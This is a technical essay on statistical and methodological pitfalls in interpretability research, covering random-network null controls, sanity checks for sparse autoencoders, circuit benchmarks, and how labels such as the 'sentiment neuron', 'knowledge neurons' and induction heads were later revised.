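*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a famous null control from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

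### Networks with nothing to find

An early case in interpretability concerned saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's answer. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that such maps can still look plausible when the classifier's weights are replaced with random numbers. A map that outlines the dog in a photograph therefore does not by itself show that the classifier relies on the dog, because a method that mostly traces edges would produce that outline for any network.

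*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar example with a version of BERT whose weights are all random. It measures the network's activity along many directions in each layer on 300 sentences from film reviews, and correlates this activity with whether each review is positive. Some of the correlations are significant at the 5 per cent level, which is expected with this many tests. In 200 independent tests with no real effect, about ten will pass by chance, and the standard correction for multiple tests should remove them.

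The paper's other result is harder to dismiss. A simple classifier trained on the random network's activations predicts the sentiment better than chance. Each word still has its own consistent vector, even if a random one, so reviews containing "dreadful" still differ from reviews containing "delightful". The right comparison is therefore with random networks instead of with guessing. If $T$ is the classifier's score on the trained network and $T_b$ its score on the $b$-th of $B$ random ones, the p-value is

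$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, for example, $\hat{p} = 4/101 \approx 0.04$.

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. A third test used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks in this test kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. But the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings, and the final ones clearly beat the random networks.

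A layer that fails this test may still encode the sentiment of a review, but the failure undermines the claim that the layer computes the sentiment or that training put it there. The choice of random network also matters. If the random network keeps the trained embeddings, as in the test with places, the comparison shows what the later layers add to them.

Labels for sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions were the networks before training. For others, they redrew the weights at random but kept their original mean and variance. As another control, they gave every token in the trained model a new random vector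 each time it occurred, so that no token had a consistent embedding.

A language model then labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing, which tests whether a label helps to identify the tokens that activate a latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, and those for inconsistent embeddings were near chance. In the smallest models, random weights scored lower than trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random weights in a one-layer model.

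Consistent embeddings may be enough for a good score because random layers can preserve superposition. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of a few active features and $D$ holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same features are active as before, but in new directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real layers are also nonlinear. Heap and colleagues ran toy experiments in which small random networks seemed to preserve or even strengthen this kind of structure, but they leave open how far this explains the results for transformers.

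A different measure did separate trained networks from random ones. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is 0 for a latent that responds to one token and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four. In the random networks entropy stayed low, so most latents responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks it rose from layer to layer, and some latents responded to many different tokens and still had a label that scored well. The control therefore counts against the average label score as evidence of learned features. It doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim this.

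Individual labels can also be wrong on a random network. One latent was most active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". A label such as "the token 'Stark'" would have fitted those examples and been correct, even though the network has learned nothing.

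### Maps that can fit any network

A null control can also show that a method is too flexible. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm that a network might follow and look for where the network stores one of the algorithm's variables. To test a candidate location, they copy the variable's value from one run into another, in both the algorithm and the network, and check whether the two outputs match. The share of cases that match is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

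To change one of the algorithm's variables, researchers need an invertible map $\phi$ from activations to those variables. They compute $\phi(h)$, replace the coordinates that belong to the variable with those from another run, and apply $\phi^{-1}$. If $\phi$ is a rotation, this patches the activations along one or more directions, as in distributed alignment search.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, it can map any network perfectly onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible output can be produced by some activation. A flexible map can then decode the input from its activation, compute the variable itself, and output an activation that produces the required result. In that case the map performs the computation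 that the researcher attributes to the network.

In experiments on the "Mary and John" task, unrestricted maps reached 100 per cent accuracy in language models with random weights. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. Perfect accuracy with an unrestricted map is therefore not evidence that a network follows an algorithm.

The proof doesn't apply to linear maps, but a linear search can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues gave an MLP block in GPT-2 small random weights and still found an effective direction in the model. Training did affect one of Sutter and colleagues' results. The longer a model had trained, the simpler the map that reached perfect accuracy. A simple map is therefore better evidence than a complex one, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

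*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the random seed, the sample or the number of tests, as with the uncorrected correlations in the random BERT.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly, for instance because it assumes a single direction and the network uses something more complicated.
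- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the measurement is not about the claim, as when researchers show that they can predict sentiment from a layer and report that the layer computes it.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks can detect much of the mismatch. Neither method resolves non-identifiability, because two rival explanations of a trained network can both do better than any explanation found for a random one.

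### Planted features

A random network can't show whether an autoencoder finds the right features in a trained one, since nobody has a list of the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each activation:

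$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which are the correct numbers. Then they checked how closely the best-matching latent pointed in each feature's direction.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost no features. With BatchTopK, one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, whereas BatchTopK only fixes the average over a batch. The data evidently contained enough information to find nearly every feature, so a lack of information does not explain why the other three designs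 failed.

In a more realistic setting, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 316,000. All four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

Those percentages count every feature equally, however common it is. Since the frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the most common fraction $q$ of the features accounts for about

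$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all the occasions on which any feature is active. The top 8 per cent account for 55 per cent of them, and the top 43 per cent for 99 per cent. If the recovered features are the most common ones, TopK missed very little of what was going on in a typical activation, and the other designs caught about half. This is little comfort to somebody who is looking for a rare feature. It is also no defence of the three designs in the first setting, where all the features were equally common.

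The experiment shows that explained variance is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. It doesn't show what share of features autoencoders recover in real models, where features are correlated and their directions may not be random. TopK also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues next trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on real activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, but kept parts of them at or near their random starting values. In some dictionaries they froze the vectors that the latents use to read the activation, and in others the vectors that the latents write. In a "soft-frozen" version, each writing vector could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

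The partly random dictionaries scored close to a fully trained one on three common tests. Their labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the trained dictionary. When a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single latent, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On causal editing, which tests whether an edit can change a city's country, for example, without changing its language, they were 0.73 and 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

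These figures are for whichever partly random dictionary did best on each test. The 0.69 comes from a dictionary with frozen writing vectors. The other two come from the soft-frozen dictionary, which scored only 0.66 at recognising concepts. Across all models and layers, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on recognising concepts and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

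The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound. A cosine of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, so a direction that starts at $s$ can end at

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $s$. It can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature it had nothing to do with at the start, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance of any soft-frozen latent coming within 0.8 of a given feature. That is correct for a feature that points in an arbitrary direction, but a latent can learn a good deal about a feature without coming so close.

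The table shows what happens as the limit on turning becomes tighter.

| Largest turn allowed | Explained variance | Recognising a concept | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0° (frozen) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Letting the directions turn by just 18 degrees closes three-quarters of the gap between frozen and fully trained directions in causal editing, and more than half of the gap in explained variance. Much of the soft-frozen dictionary's success on these two measures therefore seems to come from what it learned. Concept recognition doesn't follow this pattern, perhaps because it depends on when a latent is active, and the reading vectors could change freely during training in all five dictionaries.

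For the same reason, the label scores are weaker evidence than they look. A label describes the text that activates a latent. That text depends on the reading vector, which the soft-frozen dictionary does not constrain. In the more relevant control, which freezes the reading vectors, only about 30 per cent of latents had labels that scored above 0.7.

An edit that does nothing gets a causal editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained dictionaries scored between 0.51 and 0.53. One frozen dictionary for Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The similar scores in these two cases mostly show that none of the dictionaries edited well. The result for layer 12 is more informative, because the soft-frozen dictionary edited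 as well as the fully trained one and both scored far above 0.5.

TopK dictionaries with frozen parts also scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success with planted features was an artefact of the synthetic setup. This doesn't follow, because if these scores can't show whether a dictionary has recovered the right features, similar scores can't show that TopK failed to.

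Ordinary training may not move the directions far either. After 5 per cent of training, one dictionary's explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its writing vectors were still close to their random starting directions. If they stay close, the soft-frozen limit restricts training only slightly. This could also help explain why dictionaries trained on the same data from different starting values learn different latents. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the frozen versions for comparison.

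### Networks with a built-in circuit

Researchers can test circuit-finding methods on networks whose circuits they have designed. Tracr, a compiler from DeepMind, turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench instead uses networks trained to implement a known circuit. The benchmark *MIB* includes one such network, built for the "Mary and John" task, and four ordinary language models whose true circuits are unknown.

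In the ordinary models, the benchmark can only measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. It scores circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections upwards. With $f(C_k)$ for the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the connections, where 1 means the same logit difference as the full model, the distance from the model is

$$\text{distance} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

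A perfect method would score close to 0. Circuits that recover nothing until they include the whole model score 0.75, because the benchmark takes no measurements between half the connections and all of them, and instead draws a straight line between those two points. Randomly chosen circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

In the network with the planted circuit, the benchmark measures the chance that a method scores a connection inside the circuit higher than one outside it. Guessing would average 0.5. The table compares the two tests, with GPT-2 small as the ordinary model.

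| Method | Distance in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP, with values from a matched input | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP, with mean values | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.30 |

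Across all the tasks and models, the version of EAP-IG that averages over inputs ranked first. But how faithful a method's circuits were poorly predicted how well it found the planted circuit, although one planted circuit is a small sample. Exact patching gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than guessing on the planted circuit. EAP with mean values was second best at finding the planted circuit, even though its circuits in GPT-2 small were quite unfaithful. The choice of replacement values probably explains some of this, because the benchmark measures faithfulness with values from a matched input, which favours methods that use them too. *MIB* suggests that exact patching suffered because it used fewer examples and because the effects of single connections don't reliably predict the effect of removing many together.

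Methods have improved since, at least on faithfulness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the same benchmark. One team dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign from one example to another. Its circuits came within 0.01 to 0.04 of the full model on the "Mary and John" task in all four models. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, their distance from the full model was 0.45, compared with 0.14 or less for EAP-IG.

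Another team averaged the scores of several methods and did best on the benchmark's second measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, scoring 2.43 in GPT-2 small compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would score 1. A score of 2.43 means that the circuits prefer the right name far more strongly than the model does, so a method can score well by finding components that help with the task, even if the resulting circuit misrepresents the model. None of the new methods has a published score on the planted circuit, so we can't tell whether they are better than earlier methods at finding a known mechanism.

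The benchmark also tests methods for finding a single variable of a proposed algorithm. For addition, the variable is whether to carry a one. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so there is a one to carry and the answer is 42. Replacing this carry variable with the one from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer to 32. Distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed algorithm to learn its directions, did best overall. Latents of sparse autoencoders were generally no better than single neurons. For example, one test in Gemma 2 2B was for the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Averaged over layers, it succeeded 79 per cent of the time with distributed alignment search, 56 per cent with neurons and 48 per cent with latents.

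No method reliably found the carry. Success was at chance in Gemma 2 2B and reached only 66 per cent in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The models may not carry at all, or they may represent the carry nonlinearly. Arad and colleagues report that one team made significant gains in finding variables with methods that included nonlinear maps. Given the proof by Sutter and colleagues, such gains are hard to interpret unless one also fits the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the map finds a carry in that network too, its success in Llama is not evidence that Llama carries.

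### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even when researchers know a network completely, an ordinary test may not pick out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two units $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is $A$ OR $B$. A proposed circuit keeps some of the units and sets the rest to 0. The circuits with $A$ alone, $B$ alone and both units all reproduce the output. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, which no reasonable preference could break because the two units are interchangeable.

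Switching single units on does distinguish the circuits. If we force $A$ to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit with $B$ alone does not include $A$, so it predicts 0.

| | Output for $X = 0$ and $X = 1$ | $X = 0$, $A$ forced to 1 | $X = 0$, $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $A$ alone | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ alone | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

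Only the circuit with both units is right every time. Switching off one unit at a time would also identify this circuit, as in the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to theirs. With $X = 1$ and $A$ forced to 0, the network still outputs 1, but the circuit with $A$ alone outputs 0.

The number of equally faithful circuits grows quickly with redundancy. If $n$ units copy the input, any circuit that keeps at least one of them is perfectly faithful. There are $2^n - 1$ such circuits, and $n$ of them are minimal because they keep only one unit. With ten copies, there are 1,023 faithful circuits, ten of which are minimal.

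Trained networks have the same problem. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues searched toy networks small enough to examine exhaustively. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible explanations, whether they looked for circuits first and then interpreted them or started from an algorithm and looked for a part of the network that matched it. Many circuits remained even when they required both faithfulness and minimality, and they also found multiple explanations for random networks. A circuit that passes these tests may therefore be one of many, which is another reason not to call it "the addition circuit". Researchers reporting honestly would list the circuits that passed or say that others might. In larger networks, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish between the competing explanations.

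In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests for circuits to supplement criteria such as faithfulness. The formula used for the sentiment classifiers also works for circuits, with faithfulness as the score, but a researcher must decide what to compare the circuit with. Comparing it with random circuits from the same trained network, like those in *MIB*, shows whether the choice of components matters. Comparing it with circuits that the same search finds in randomised networks shows whether the search can succeed when there is nothing to find. A circuit can pass the first comparison but fail the second, and one that passes both can still have equally good rivals, as $A$ and $B$ do.

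With $B$ randomised networks, no p-value can be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, so a single test needs only twenty to reach a p-value just below 0.05. Separate claims about many components need more. Testing each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small at an overall level of 5 per cent, with the simplest correction for multiple tests, would require almost 2,900 randomised networks.

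## Names that later experiments revised

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, a habit he called the "wishful mnemonic". Such names describe what a researcher would like the program to do, whatever it really does, as Paine explains in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2009), a summary of McDermott's paper of the same title. McDermott advised researchers to call the main loop "G0034" and then try to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. A researcher who calls it UNDERSTAND "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself", he wrote in a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). He admitted to the habit too. He thought the General Problem Solver program should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", according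 to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*.

The researcher in McDermott's example wrote the loop, so anyone who doubted its name could read the code. The components of a trained network are learned rather than written by a programmer, so a label is often the only description a reader has. Templeton and colleagues also give their latents serial numbers, which are neutral names like McDermott's G0034, but papers and headlines use the labels.

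Later experiments changed what readers can infer from five well-known names. The researchers who introduced them had mostly hedged, but other papers that cited the names came to treat at least one as more certain.

### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*). The network was an LSTM, an older kind that reads text one step at a time and carries forward a fixed set of numbers, here 4,096. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers to separate positive reviews from negative ones, and noticed that it relied heavily on one of them, which they called the sentiment unit. The name that lasted, "sentiment neuron", came from the company's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (OpenAI, 2017).

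The evidence was good. A cut-off on this one unit correctly classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the model wrote reviews that mostly matched that sentiment, although one of the "negative" samples opens with "Great little item".

"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" inferred that a single unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment, because adding the other units improved the classifier's accuracy by only 0.58 points. But the other units would also add very little if they carried the same information, even if they could classify sentiment just as well without that unit.

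In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this by retraining the classifier without the neuron among its inputs. The table gives the accuracy on four sets of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford film sentences | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
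| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and accuracy rose slightly on the Stanford sentences. On all four datasets, the other 4,095 units together performed better than the neuron alone. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most of them outperformed the neuron.

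This disproves the claim that nearly all the information is in one place, but it is weaker evidence about how the network works. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier but left it in the running network, so the other units computed their values with it in place, and some may have got their information from it. The experiment also does not affect the steering result, so the localisation claim that the unit influences the sentiment of generated reviews still stands.

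In another test, they added "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford sentence, and the accuracy of the classifier with all units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, close to chance. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text stayed at about 89 per cent. The units' final values evidently depend far too much on the last few words. The test involved all the units, so it doesn't show how the sentiment neuron behaves alone, but the result fits Radford and colleagues' description of that neuron as a running estimate of *local* sentiment.

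That description has held up better than the name. It is still defensible to call the neuron "a unit that tracks the sentiment of recent text in reviews", but not "the unit" that does so. Donnelly and Roegiest also found a strongly predictive neuron in their own copy of the network, so its appearance was not due to chance. The paper presented the small gap as "suggesting" its conclusion, whereas the announcement stated without qualification that the neuron contains almost all of the sentiment signal, though it also called the underlying phenomena "more mysterious than clear".

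### Facts stored in neurons and middle layers

The idea that a language model stores a fact in a particular place comes in two versions, one about neurons and one about layers.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They hid the word "Dublin" in several differently worded sentences and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons contributed to the right answer. For each wording they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum, then discarded those that only some of the wordings shared. They named the remaining neurons, an average of 4.13 per fact, knowledge neurons. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31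 per cent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect.

Dai and colleagues adjusted the sharing threshold until the average number of neurons came out between two and five, so the small number is less impressive than it sounds. The fall of 29 per cent is relative, so a probability of 0.60 would drop to 0.43, which may well leave the right answer in first place. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts about different relations. Some of the neurons may therefore respond to the relation rather than the particular fact.

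Meng, Bau and colleagues made the claim about layers in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the input with noise. In GPT-2 XL, they added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored one clean activation at a time to measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the contributions of MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies those facts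 to the end of the prompt.

They tested the proposal by changing a fact. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of an MLP block, $W$, as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key $k_*$ is the vector that enters this matrix at the subject's last token. The value $v_*$ is an output that they optimise until the model gives the new answer, such as "Paris". The edited matrix is

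$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, so the subject now retrieves the new value. Any key $k$ for which $(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k = 0$ retrieves what it did before. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

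The edit's success does not show that the fact was stored at the edited layer. The vector $v_*$ is optimised to make the rest of the model produce "Paris". A vector that does this might exist at many layers, including layers that had contributed nothing to "Seattle". An edit at one of those layers would override a fact stored elsewhere.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing with editing one fact at a time. They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, and 652 facts that it knew. If editing works by overwriting the stored fact, an edit at layer 6 should succeed best for facts that tracing locates near layer 6. They scored each edit as a share of the possible improvement,

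$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Knowing which layer they had edited explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the score. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts had their largest tracing effect in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from the layers people usually edit, and edits to the usual layers changed them anyway.

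Causal tracing may have added little for ROME because there was little variance left to explain. ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from that layer, and a measure that barely varies can't correlate strongly with anything. Their other experiments partly address this by testing three more editing methods and four more goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 points. It helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noised subject, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing.

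Hase and colleagues still take causal tracing to show where the model carries information about a fact, but they treat where best to edit that fact as a separate question. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, which is close to Hase and colleagues' explanation of why so many layers can be edited. The result removes the support that successful editing seemed to give to the localisation. Makelov and colleagues propose that the mismatch can arise because an edit of this kind can work through a dormant pathway, like the one in their three-unit network. Causal tracing itself also has a weakness, since Zhang and Nanda found that its peak in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL hardly stands out when one swaps the subject for another instead of adding noise.

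*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separately challenged the word "knowledge" by running Dai and colleagues' search on grammar. The search traced the choice between "this" and "these" to two neurons in BERT, just as it traces a fact to a handful. It picked out the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Niu and colleagues conclude that this neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. Suppressing it made the model less likely to use "several" and "various", which were not part of the search. That result fits the name "plural neuron", but suppression also lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but isn't grammatically plural, since English allows "scattered rioting". Suppression changed the model's choice between singular and plural in at most 5.2 per cent of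 cases.

They then tested whether a ROME edit also changes the model's answers when a sentence is reversed or a word is replaced with a synonym. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. ROME changed the targeted answer more than 96 per cent of the time but did much worse on reversed sentences and synonyms.

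The toothache example is the more damaging of these two failures, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" should lead to the same entry if the entry is about the ailment. A memory that looks things up by subject, however, could hold "Canada, capital: Ottawa" and "Ottawa, capital of: Canada" as separate entries, so we shouldn't expect an edit to the first to change the second. Niu and colleagues propose the name "token expression patterns". A less drastic revision would keep the word "associations" from Meng and colleagues' title and say that the MLP blocks associate a subject, as worded, with an answer, which is a much weaker claim than that they store facts.

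Dai and colleagues called their work "preliminary studies" and a "proof of concept". They introduced their central claim, that knowledge neurons are responsible for expressing factual knowledge, with "We hypothesize". *Kformer* (2022) repeats the claim in nearly the same words but leaves out "We hypothesize". *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses the neurons' activity as an indicator that a model is recalling a fact, though it lists as an assumption that a fact keeps the same neurons across contexts. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), published after both critiques, says that earlier work had "demonstrated the existence of knowledge neurons".

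### Negative name movers

In the "Mary and John" task, GPT-2 small's two Negative Name Mover Heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to, which is usually the right one. The label accurately describes what Wang and colleagues saw. They were unsure why a model would learn to lower the score of its own answer, but guessed that the heads might make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong.

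Every answer in that task is a name, so the experiments couldn't show whether the heads act specifically on names or lower the probability of any word the model is about to repeat. Both explanations predict the same result for "Mary", but only the second predicts an effect on text without names.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends from the last position to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, so "war" becomes the top prediction. More generally, when earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does that doesn't fit this description, what remained accounted for 76.9 per cent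 of its effect on the model's predictions.

"Name" was therefore too narrow, and "negative" was misleading. The head suppresses the right answer in "Mary and John" sentences because the word the model is about to copy happens to be correct. Over text in general, it makes the model less overconfident about repeating words. The new description also explains some self-repair. If a researcher removes the heads that copy "Mary", head 10.7 has less of a prediction to suppress, so it pushes "Mary" down less and the logit difference partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair in one narrow task to this effect. In a related finding, Gupta and colleagues report that small Pythia models have more suppression to release than large ones.

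The same kind of suppression can also help with the task, by lowering the score of the wrong name. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied models of three sizes, up to a billion parameters. In each, it looked for the head whose replacement by its average most weakened the preference for the right name over the repeated one. This suppression head attended from the last position to the second "John", with average weights of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53 from the smallest model to the largest. The study also traced the heads back through training and found that the models first learned to copy the repeated name, which for a time made them worse than chance, and developed suppression later.

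The attention weights alone wouldn't justify calling these heads suppressors, since the S-Inhibition Heads of GPT-2 small also attend to the second "John" and help. Those heads reduce other heads' attention to "John", whereas a copy suppression head directly lowers the model's score for the word. The description also leaves out nearly a quarter of what head 10.7 does. "Copy suppression head" is still clearly the best supported name here, because McDougall and colleagues tested it on the kind of text the model was trained on and measured how much it leaves out.

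### Induction heads as the source of in-context learning

Induction heads are described as continuing a repeated sequence by copying, and nobody has needed to revise that description. Researchers have revised the larger claim that these heads are the main source of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern or task from the prompt without further training.

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th word-piece of a text than the 50th. This measure improved suddenly at the same stage of training that induction heads appeared. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that the evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and in the abstract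 they described their evidence as a whole as "preliminary and indirect".

Another kind of head could produce the same correlation. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a good model answers "small", which it can't have copied because the word isn't in the prompt. In 2023, Todd and colleagues reported heads, known as function vector heads, whose outputs carry something like the instruction "give the opposite". Adding those outputs to a run on an unrelated prompt makes the model perform the task there. Some heads score highly as both induction heads and function vector heads, so removing the top induction heads also removes some function vector heads, and the damage can't be attributed to the loss of induction alone.

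In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and function vector heads separately in 12 language models, leaving in place any head that was both. Accuracy on tasks defined by a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, and more so in the larger models. They also found that many function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. This would explain why in-context learning improves just when induction heads appear, even if induction itself contributes little to it in the finished model.

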